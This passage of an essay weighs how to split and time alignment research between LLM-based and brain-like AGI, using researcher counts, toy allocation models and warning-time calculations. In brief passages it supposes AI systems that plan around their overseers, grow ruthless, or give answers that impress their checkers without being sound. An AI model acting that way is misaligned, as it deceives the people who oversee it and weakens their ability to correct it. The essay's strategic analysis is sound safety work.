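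Christiano's last main reason was timing. If AGI comes late, many more people will have worked on alignment by then, so an hour of work today will make less difference. He guessed that an hour of work today matters perhaps ten times as much if AGI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later. He also thought that early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI comes early, in which case it is certainly prosaic, and that late AGI has an even chance of being prosaic. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is then 65%. If work on early AGI counts ten times as much, prosaic AGI gets

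(0.3 × 10 + 0.35) / (0.3 × 10 + 0.7) ≈ 91%

of the weight. The factor of ten helps prosaic AI less if brain-like AI could also come early, and Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years allows for that.

### DeepMind's bet on the current approach

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rests on a similar judgement. Shah, Irpan and colleagues assume that developers will keep building the most advanced AI in broadly the current way. They find it plausible that very capable AI will arrive by 2030, so they want safety methods that developers could quickly apply to their existing systems.

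They see no sign that progress is about to stop. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Together these trends multiply effective computing power by

4 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 11

each year. Shah and colleagues think both could plausibly continue until 2030.

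They also doubt that a rival approach will take over soon, because companies have built data centres and trained staff for the current one, investors have little reason to fund alternatives while it keeps improving, and no alternative looks nearly as promising. They admit that rising costs could make a cheaper method more attractive. Byrnes expects such a method. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that a human-level brain-like AI could be trained on something like one gaming graphics card, in which case owning data centres would do little to protect LLM developers from competitors. But that guess depends on disputed views about what the brain computes.

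Shah and colleagues define the current approach broadly, as using large amounts of computing power and data for learning and search. Their definition includes AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning, and their examples of alternatives are uploaded human minds and programs that hardly learn. By this definition, brain-like AI could be a continuation of the current approach, so their assumption could be correct even if Byrnes is right about AGI.

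The plan differs more clearly from Byrnes's priorities in leaving goal drift, in which a system's aims change as it forms new concepts, to future work. Shah and colleagues thought LLMs were still too weak at learning new things while in use for this to be a pressing problem, and cited the ARC-AGI benchmark as a test of that skill. They added that developers should keep watching for improvement. The best LLM score on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the test, rose from under 1% at its release in March 2026 to over 60% by September, so this reason for waiting has weakened.

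If progress stalls, much of DeepMind's plan will become irrelevant, but there will also be much less danger. Shah and colleagues say they will have to rethink the plan fundamentally if a different approach takes over. They therefore think research that takes longer to produce results, such as the mathematical theory of agents, is also worth doing. They don't mention brain-like AI there, but the same reasoning supports studying it.

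### Do the probabilities matter?

Byrnes argues in the first post of his series that researchers should prepare for every plausible kind of AGI, since nobody knows which kind people will build. If they do, he adds, the exact probability of each kind hardly matters. He isn't asking people to stop working on LLMs, and says in *Foom & Doom 1* that he doesn't want to discourage anyone from preparing for the possibility that he is wrong about LLMs.

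His case for starting early depends partly on how fast he expects brain-like AI to improve. He guesses that getting from the first impressive system to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. A team of 30 could do that in a year or less, which would leave very little time to begin alignment research. Most researchers expect a much slower transition. If they are right, waiting would be less risky.

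Byrnes is right that we can decide to prepare for something without knowing exactly how likely it is. A hospital should plan for both fires and floods, but one in a desert shouldn't spend half its safety budget on flood barriers. Alignment research also has a limited budget, so how it divides that budget between brain-like AI and AI like today's should depend partly on how likely each is.

Christiano's 2019 interview includes a rough calculation that makes this concrete. He guessed that failed alignment would cost 10% of the future's expected value, and that a large research effort could reduce this to 5%. One more researcher might achieve a thousandth of that improvement, or

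5% / 1,000 = 1 in 20,000

of everything at stake. He stressed that he had made the numbers up. But if this were the benefit in a case that was certain to arise, it would be 1 in 25,000 for a case with an 80% chance and 1 in 2 million for a case with a 1% chance. For someone choosing between the two, or a funder with one more grant to give, that difference is enormous.

The number of people already working on each case also matters, because the thousandth researcher on a problem usually adds less than the fifth.

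### How is the work divided now?

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives the most detailed breakdown of researcher numbers. It estimates that the equivalent of one to five full-time researchers work on brain-like AGI safety, and names only Byrnes. Another four work on a related programme about how people learn things like trust and honesty. Over 500 people "in some sense" work on adjusting the behaviour of existing LLMs, mostly in the companies that make them.

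These figures are rough. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a reader from AE Studio complained that the entry on its work listed papers that didn't exist. Many of the 500 also spend time making products more useful, which isn't always alignment research.

A separate count in September 2025 found about 620 full-time staff at 68 technical AI safety organisations and listed only one person, Byrnes, as working on brain-like AGI safety. Some people outside that category do relevant work, including roughly 29 in three university groups that study the safety of reinforcement learning. The count missed many academics and people at organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety.

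Byrnes estimates that "probably >95%" of people in alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. His estimate is about what people expect, which may differ from what they study. He says many of them agree, when asked, that AI methods might change a lot, but then answer every other question as if they won't.

Probably about 1% of technical researchers work specifically on brain-like AI. Whether that is too few depends on how likely and how dangerous such AI is, and on how much the other 99% are already helping.

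### A simple model of the split

The following model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the numbers that go into it. Let w be the weight on prosaic AI, which is its probability multiplied by how much research would help, rescaled so that the weights on the two kinds of AI add up to one. Let t be the transfer, the share of its worth that research on one kind keeps for the other. If a share s of researchers work on prosaic AI, the total value is

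w × log(s + t(1 − s)) + (1 − w) × log((1 − s) + ts)

The logarithms mean that each doubling of effort brings the same benefit, so going from 5 researchers to 10 helps as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The best prosaic share is

s = (w(1 + t) − t) / (1 − t)

If this is above one, everyone should work on prosaic AI, and if it is below zero, nobody should.

Suppose prosaic AI has an 80% chance of coming first and research would help equally in both cases, so that w is 0.8. If research would help three times as much in the brain-like case, w falls to

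0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 3) ≈ 0.57

Alignment research could help more with brain-like AI if LLMs would probably turn out fairly well anyway because they imitate people, while brain-like AI would be disastrous without a new idea. Suppose research could cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5% with AI like today's and from 60% to 45% with brain-like AI. The reduction would then be three times as large in the brain-like case. But research could also help less in that case, if aligning brain-like AI is so hard that early work achieves almost nothing.

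| Weight on prosaic AI | Best prosaic share, no transfer | Transfer of 0.1 | Transfer of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 87% | 100% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 26% | 17% |

Transfer is a reason to concentrate on one kind of AI, because work on that kind also helps with the other. Suppose all of 100 researchers work on prosaic AI, w is 0.8 and t is 0.25. Their work is worth as much for brain-like AI as the work of 25 specialists. If one of them switches, effort on prosaic AI falls from 100 to 99.25, a loss of 0.75%, and effort on brain-like AI rises from 25 to 25.75, a gain of 3%. Weighted by w and 1 − w, the loss is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and the gain is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the switch has no net benefit. With no transfer, that person would be the only one preparing for brain-like AI, and the switch would be extremely valuable.

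By the same reasoning, Byrnes's remark about probabilities is nearly right when transfer is low. Suppose 600 people work on prosaic AI and five on brain-like AI. With no transfer, the next researcher should choose brain-like AI as long as its weight is above about 1%, so it hardly matters whether the true figure is 10% or 40%. With a transfer of 0.1, the threshold rises to about 10%. With 0.25, it rises to about 20%, which is close enough to many people's estimates that the probability matters a great deal.

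Transfer also affects how much a bad split matters. If w is 0.8 and there is no transfer, moving from today's 1% on brain-like AI to the best split would help as much as making the whole field 54% larger. With a transfer of 0.1, it would help only as much as making the field 5% larger. If research would also help three times as much in the brain-like case, that 5% rises to 44%.

### When would transfer favour more work on brain-like AI?

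In the model, research carries over equally well in both directions, but this may be wrong. Work on reward functions already helps with LLM agents, while work on prompts and written principles would probably help much less with brain-like AI. If prosaic research keeps a tenth of its value when applied to brain-like AI, but brain-like research keeps half of its value when applied to prosaic AI, the best share for prosaic research at w = 0.8 falls from 87% to 69%.

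A more serious problem is that the model treats transferred work as a substitute for specialised work. Suppose a safe brain-like AI needs both good limits on its permissions and a good reward function. LLM research may supply most of the first and almost none of the second. Doubling the amount of LLM research wouldn't fill that gap, and better limits could make work on the reward function more valuable by giving developers more time to correct mistakes in it. Researchers should judge transfer separately for each missing part, because an average transfer of 0.25 wouldn't justify having nobody work on the reward function.

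The assumption of diminishing returns could also be wrong. A single researcher may achieve little without colleagues who can find mistakes and try out ideas. If a problem needs ten people before it yields anything, the first one or two would achieve nothing unless others followed. It would then be better either to build a large enough group or to leave the subject alone.

A 1% share for research on brain-like AI seems too small, because the evidence suggests that transfer is low for the parts of the problem that worry Byrnes most. The field could get most of the benefit without reaching the ideal split. With w at 0.8 and transfer at 0.1, raising the share from 1% to 5%, or about 30 people out of 600, would bring about 60% of the gain from raising it to the ideal 13%.

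### Who could do the work?

Even 30 people might be hard to find quickly. Research on human social instincts requires people who can read papers on the hypothalamus and understand reinforcement learning, and few have studied both. If the number of specialists doubled every year, growing from 5 to 30 would take nearly three years. Reward function design is easier to expand because it mostly needs people who already know reinforcement learning, and it is also the most likely to help with LLMs.

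Ideas for brain-like AI are also harder to test. Someone with an idea for making an LLM more honest can often test it within days, as AE Studio did with its burglar. Researchers can try a reward function for brain-like AI on a small game-playing agent, but the result may not hold for a system that can plan around its overseers. Testing a theory of compassion in mice or people can take years. An early reader of Byrnes's series liked the idea of alignment researchers trying a wider range of approaches, but had been underwhelmed by earlier brain-based work. Without good tests, funders have difficulty telling a promising theory from a merely elaborate one, which is a reason to expand the research in steps and pay for experiments that could prove a theory wrong.

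The best split for the field may not be the best split for each organisation. DeepMind and Anthropic have access to LLMs that outsiders can't study closely, so their safety teams have good reason to concentrate on those. Universities and independent institutes give up less by working on brain-like AI. Byrnes, for example, doesn't need a frontier model for most of his work.

For an individual, ability and interest can easily outweigh the average difference in value between the two areas. In the example with 600 people on prosaic AI and five on brain-like AI, a w of 0.8 and a transfer of 0.1 make the next researcher about twice as valuable on brain-like AI. A neuroscientist who already knows some reinforcement learning should probably work on brain-like AI, but an engineer who would be three times as productive on LLMs should stay with them.

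## Should the two be studied in parallel or one after the other?

How many people should work on brain-like AI is a separate question from when they should start. The field could put everyone on LLMs now and turn to brain-like AI once somebody shows it is coming. Whether that would work depends on how long the research on brain-like AI would take and how much warning researchers would get.

### The case for prosaic AI first

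If LLMs can reach AGI, they will probably do so before any other kind of AI, so it makes sense to prepare for that danger first. Researchers who wait to study brain-like AI will also know more about how it works, and may even have its code to test. By then, aligned LLMs might do much of the research for them.

Byrnes accepts part of this. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, he writes that if prosaic AGI were about five years away, researchers would almost certainly not need to think about brain-like AGI or any other programme. He calls this "an awfully big 'if'" and now thinks LLMs will never reach AGI. But the Metaculus forecasts put AGI within about six years, so anyone who believes them should take his concession seriously.

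The concession may go too far, though. It holds if the first AGI either causes a catastrophe or makes later AI safe. But LLM-based AGI might invent brain-like AI, which would then need to be aligned too. Some researchers who focus on LLMs expect LLM agents to discover the next kind of AI. Byrnes doubts it, because he expects LLMs to remain helpful tools for human researchers, like search engines and programming libraries. He adds that he isn't sure he would care if LLMs did make the discovery, because the danger he works on begins afterward.

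Developers might also gradually turn LLMs into something more brain-like. In the interview with Liron, Byrnes said that LLMs can't keep building new ideas on top of new ideas for very long, because what they discover stays in their input and never reaches their weights. He expects that if someone found a way to keep updating the weights with good new knowledge, the LLMs would become less friendly and more ruthless. Researchers who had planned to deal with prosaic AI first would then face both problems at once.

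### Why Byrnes expects little warning

Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like AI first seems at all relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He thinks this would take at most two years of calendar time, and possibly none, since a single training run might pass both points in the same week. By his account, a similar step takes millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*.

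Byrnes's main reason is that brain-like AI can't pick up many human skills quickly by imitation, as LLMs do. Imitation made LLMs useful long before they could do everything people do. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Until it could do intellectual work that LLMs can't, few people would pay for it or take much notice. Byrnes thinks anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from reaching that point.

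Once a brain-like AI had got that far, developers could give it more simulated neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn. If some part still didn't work, they could look for the brain's solution in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers, which would make much more sense to people who understood the brain's overall method.

He doesn't expect a shortage of computing power to slow anyone down either. He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, which around ten data-centre chips might complete in a couple of weeks. A commenter estimated in 2025 that a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime would cost about $200,000, and perhaps $30,000 five years later. If that much computation is enough, many small groups could afford to try.

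Byrnes thinks that just before the breakthrough, the field will probably resemble probabilistic programming today, a branch of AI that most people ignore, though it has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses. A company with a long lead and well-kept secrets could slow down to run safety tests, but he thinks this would gain months rather than years.

### The case for slower change

Greenblatt expects the first brain-like systems to be very inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts. Researchers would need time to close that gap, so he thinks someone with a huge cluster of chips will build a system that can automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

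He also thinks the history of Go counts against Byrnes. Programs took many years to get from the level of ordinary players to that of the best. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power moved AlphaZero up by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. He puts a skilled player two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5. To climb the 5.5 between them, he thinks, a program needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase by the time it matches the best people. If that rate held for the whole climb, it would take

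10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000

times as much computing power.

This would be a serious obstacle for a system that already filled a data centre. But if Byrnes is right that a gaming card is enough to reach human level, a leading AI company could supply 38,000 times as much computing power with chips it already owns. The argument from Go therefore depends on Greenblatt's other claim, that the first versions will be inefficient.

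Another commenter argues that because evolution changes animals in small steps and keeps the changes that help, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate improvements, perhaps twenty, each useful by itself. On this view, an AI with only some of them should work moderately well, and researchers might need years to find the rest. Someone else replied that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, but a piece-by-piece copy of a finished engine may not move until the last piece is in place.

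Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well. He says people will ignore it until then because LLMs will do the same things better. That may be true of customers and investors, but alignment researchers could start testing reward functions on an unimpressive system, as long as they recognised it as an early form of brain-like AI.

Christiano also expects slower change, and his test is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which people would notice. He argues that developers would use speed, scale and copying to make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reached human level, so these advantages wouldn't all arrive at once afterwards. Byrnes replies that something else would then have to hold progress back, and he can't see what.

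Greenblatt's answer, that early versions will be inefficient, seems the best available, since new AI methods have usually needed a lot of refinement. But he expects only "more than a year" between the first system that transforms AI research and a cheap superintelligence, so even on his view there may not be enough time for a research programme that hasn't started.

### When is early work worth most?

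In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on a distant danger does the most good. He thought we are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone who works on a danger decades ahead may choose the wrong danger or the wrong remedy, or solve something others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specialised research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

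Other kinds of work are more valuable when people do them early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, its researchers should find out as soon as possible. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. An hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in order, with one stage finished before the next can start. Ord was least sure how much this last point mattered.

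He concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on choosing directions and building up the field, and leave more of the specialised research for later. When he wrote, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. Twelve years have passed and many forecasts have moved closer, so his argument now supports less delay.

Ord also allowed for some early research to find out whether a danger is real and to give the subject credibility. Much of Byrnes's work fits this exception, because he aims partly to find out whether brain-like AI would be prone to catastrophic accidents. A reader of Ord's article added that interesting research is better at attracting researchers than talk about doing research, which attracts people who like to talk about it.

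Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considered what to do when nobody knows the date. Like Christiano, he thought that work aimed at early AI gains value because fewer people will have time to do it. As in the model of how to split researchers, he assumed that each doubling of the total work helps equally, so an extra hour is worth less when it joins a larger total. The value of an hour aimed at early AI, divided by the value of an hour aimed at late AI, is then

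(probability of early / probability of late) × (relevance of work on early / relevance of work on late) × (total work on late / total work on early)

Relevance means how useful today's work would still turn out to be.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, counting AI within 20 years as early and AI in the following 50 as late. The median estimates give

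0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Work aimed at early AI therefore came out about three times as valuable, even though early AI was much less likely. A second model, in which work done now attracts more work later, gave a ratio of 0.66, which favoured late AI. The estimates also varied a lot; those for the last factor, for example, ranged from 1.4 to 30. He concluded that the two cases were of broadly similar value and suggested separate efforts for each.

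His formula gives a surprising answer if prosaic AI is the early case and brain-like AI the late one. Suppose prosaic AI is four times as likely to come first, and today's work on it is 1.5 times as relevant. If 600 people work on it for 5 years, they will do 3,000 person-years of work, while five people who work on brain-like AI for 15 years will do 75. Ignoring any transfer between the two, the ratio is

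4 × 1.5 × 75 / 3,000 = 0.15

so an hour on brain-like AI is worth nearly seven times as much as an hour on prosaic AI. Cotton-Barratt's argument favoured early AI because he expected late AI to receive far more work in total, and in this example it receives far less.

But suppose all 600 people switch to brain-like AI for two years when the warning comes. That would add 1,200 person-years and raise the ratio to about 2.6, which favours working on prosaic AI now. Waiting therefore makes sense only if people would switch in time, and if 600 of them could do in two years what a few people would have done over many years. The second condition is unlikely to hold if much of the research has to be done in sequence.

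Similar arguments apply to when to spend money. Earlier studies had advised patient donors to invest and spend more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, favours spending more now because AGI might be less than ten years away.

### Could researchers catch up after a warning?

Suppose the research would take L years at today's pace, and researchers get W years of warning. If they wait for the warning, they will finish in time only if they then work at least

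L / W

times as fast as they would today. Ten years of research with two years' warning requires a factor of 5. If researchers have already done six of the ten years, four remain and the factor falls to 2. The table shows the required speed-up for a ten-year programme.

| Years of work already done | 5 years' warning | 2 years' warning | 1 year's warning | 6 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
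| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 6 | None | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | None | None | 2 | 4 |

With no warning, which Byrnes considers possible, no speed-up would be enough.

Part of the speed-up could come from knowing which design to work on. Christiano's bound limits this part to a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. A fivefold speed-up from this alone would require that researchers' best guess today have no more than a 20% chance of being right. Ord's factor of ten would require no more than a 10% chance, unless researchers also gained from something else.

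Researchers who waited until the AI existed would probably have better tools and a working system to experiment on. Christiano thought that having a prosaic AGI to study might let people work several times more efficiently, but that it wouldn't take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem. Those who waited for brain-like AI might learn more, because nobody today can write even a rough version of its code, but they would still need ideas worth testing on it.

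Some of the work can't go faster, however many people join in. Mice take the same time to grow up, and a study of how people's feelings towards a friend change over a year takes a year. Suppose H of the L years can't be shortened. The rest then has to fit into what is left of the warning, so the required speed-up for the rest is

(L − H) / (W − H)

If ten years of research must be finished within two years of a warning, it has to go 5 times as fast as normal. If one of those ten years can't be shortened, the other nine must be done in the one year left, so they have to go 9 times as fast. Doing the fixed year's work before the warning lowers that to 4.5. If two or more years can't be shortened and nobody has started them, the work will be late however fast the rest goes. Researchers should therefore start with the work they can't speed up later, even if other projects look more exciting.

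A safety method is of little use if the people who build AI don't believe they need it, and getting people to agree may be the slowest part. Byrnes points out in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* that evolution and plate tectonics took decades to be widely accepted. If someone proved that a certain AI design could never be safe, the people who had built their careers on it wouldn't all drop it immediately.

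Early results can also affect which kind of AI people build. Enrico Fermi worked out how to control a nuclear chain reaction before he started one, so he could build the controls into the first reactor. If researchers learn now that some approach to AGI is especially dangerous, funders and engineers can favour another. The same finding would help much less after companies had spent years on the dangerous approach.

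Nobody knows whether L is ten years. Aligning brain-like AI might take two years or fifty, or be impossible. This uncertainty is another reason to start, because early work would help researchers find out how long the rest will take.

### Could AI do the later work?

The most optimistic argument for waiting is that AI could make alignment research five or ten times faster. If AI sped it up by only a factor of 1.9, the speedup METR measured for progress at Anthropic, researchers who had already done six of the ten years of work would almost finish in time, but those who had done none would finish far too late.

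Alignment research may speed up less than that, because AI systems make the fastest progress where a program can score each attempt. Some alignment problems have a score like this, for example the share of a model's answers that are deceptive, but a good score can mislead. AE Studio greatly reduced that share in its burglar test, but perhaps only by confusing the model. An AI told to lower the share might have found the same method and stopped there, and a person would still have had to check whether the model had become more honest.

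The central problem for brain-like AI is whether a reward function would keep a system honest after years of learning. Researchers can't measure that until such a system exists, so for now they have to judge arguments, and METR found in its tests that today's models are weak at this.

Faster models would also help less because of this weakness, since people would have to do the judging themselves, at their usual speed. If judging takes up two of the ten years, it would use up a two-year warning even if AI did everything else instantly.

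Byrnes also objects that an AI that doesn't care about solving alignment would at best try to impress the people who check its work, and wrong ideas about alignment have often impressed people. He is happy to use LLMs where they help, but he doesn't expect them to become independent researchers. He thinks any brain-like AI good enough to contribute to alignment research would find it much easier to invent superintelligence. By that stage, inventing superintelligence would need only a little more trial and error, while alignment research requires foreseeing problems that have never occurred.

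It would also matter how much AI sped up the building of brain-like AI. Suppose LLMs make alignment research b times as fast and make the final steps towards superintelligence a times as fast. The warning then shrinks from W to W/a, so waiting works only if

b / a ≥ L / W

If LLMs made alignment research and AI development both five times as fast, ten years of alignment research would take two years, but two years' warning would shrink to less than five months. The research would still take five times as long as the time available.

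The weak point in the plan to let LLMs deal with whatever comes next is that LLMs good enough to invent brain-like AI will probably also speed up its development a great deal, and its developers will have clear scores to aim for. The plan could still work if companies assigned many more aligned LLMs to safety, or if those LLMs persuaded companies to hold back the new system until it was safe. But having aligned LLMs doesn't guarantee that companies would choose to do either.

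But LLMs can already help with research that has begun. A small group that starts now can use each new model as it comes out, and will learn which questions to give the models and which answers not to trust. People who start after the warning would have to learn the same things in much less time.

### A staged plan

These arguments favour studying both kinds of AI at once, but doing different work on each. Most researchers would keep working on LLMs, where the danger is probably closer and they can test their ideas now. A few dozen would work on the parts of the brain-like problem that take longest or could change the field's direction. They could study human social instincts, design reward functions, test those functions on small agents that plan and keep learning, and train people who could teach others later. Much of the detailed engineering can wait, because it depends on a design that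 nobody has yet.

If brain-like AI began to seem nearer, the group studying it would grow, starting with people who already work on reinforcement learning. Once someone had a working system, much of the field would switch to brain-like AI and test the methods already prepared for it. The field could agree now on what should trigger each of these shifts.

| Observation | What it would suggest | Response |
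|---|---|---|
| An AI with no pretraining on human text does useful intellectual work that LLMs can't | Byrnes's short warning has begun | Move a large part of the field immediately |
| A small new system learns many kinds of task with far less data and computing power than an LLM | The warning may be close, even if the system isn't useful yet | Expand the group and test reward functions on the system |
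| Developers release LLMs whose weights keep changing during use | Prosaic AI is acquiring brain-like problems | Move LLM researchers to reward design and changing aims |
| LLMs improve for two more years at tasks with a score but hardly at judgement or long projects | AGI may need another method | Shift people gradually towards brain-like AI |
| LLMs build a large company without help, or solve alignment problems to the satisfaction of sceptical experts | Byrnes is probably wrong about the limits of LLMs | Concentrate on LLMs and give them more of the brain-like research |

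The field should be willing to act on weak evidence from the second row. If 60 of 600 people moved for a year because of a false alarm, work on LLMs would lose a tenth of its effort that year, and some of what those 60 learned about reward would still be useful. But if the alarm was real and the field spent the first of its two years deciding whether to believe it, the required speed-up would double from 5 to 10.

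Someone also has to look for these signs in papers that few people read, since Byrnes expects the decisive work to look like a minor specialty until very late. Whoever finds a sign will have to be careful about announcing it. Byrnes fears that progress would become even faster once people learned how the new AI worked, so a public warning could shorten the time left to prepare.
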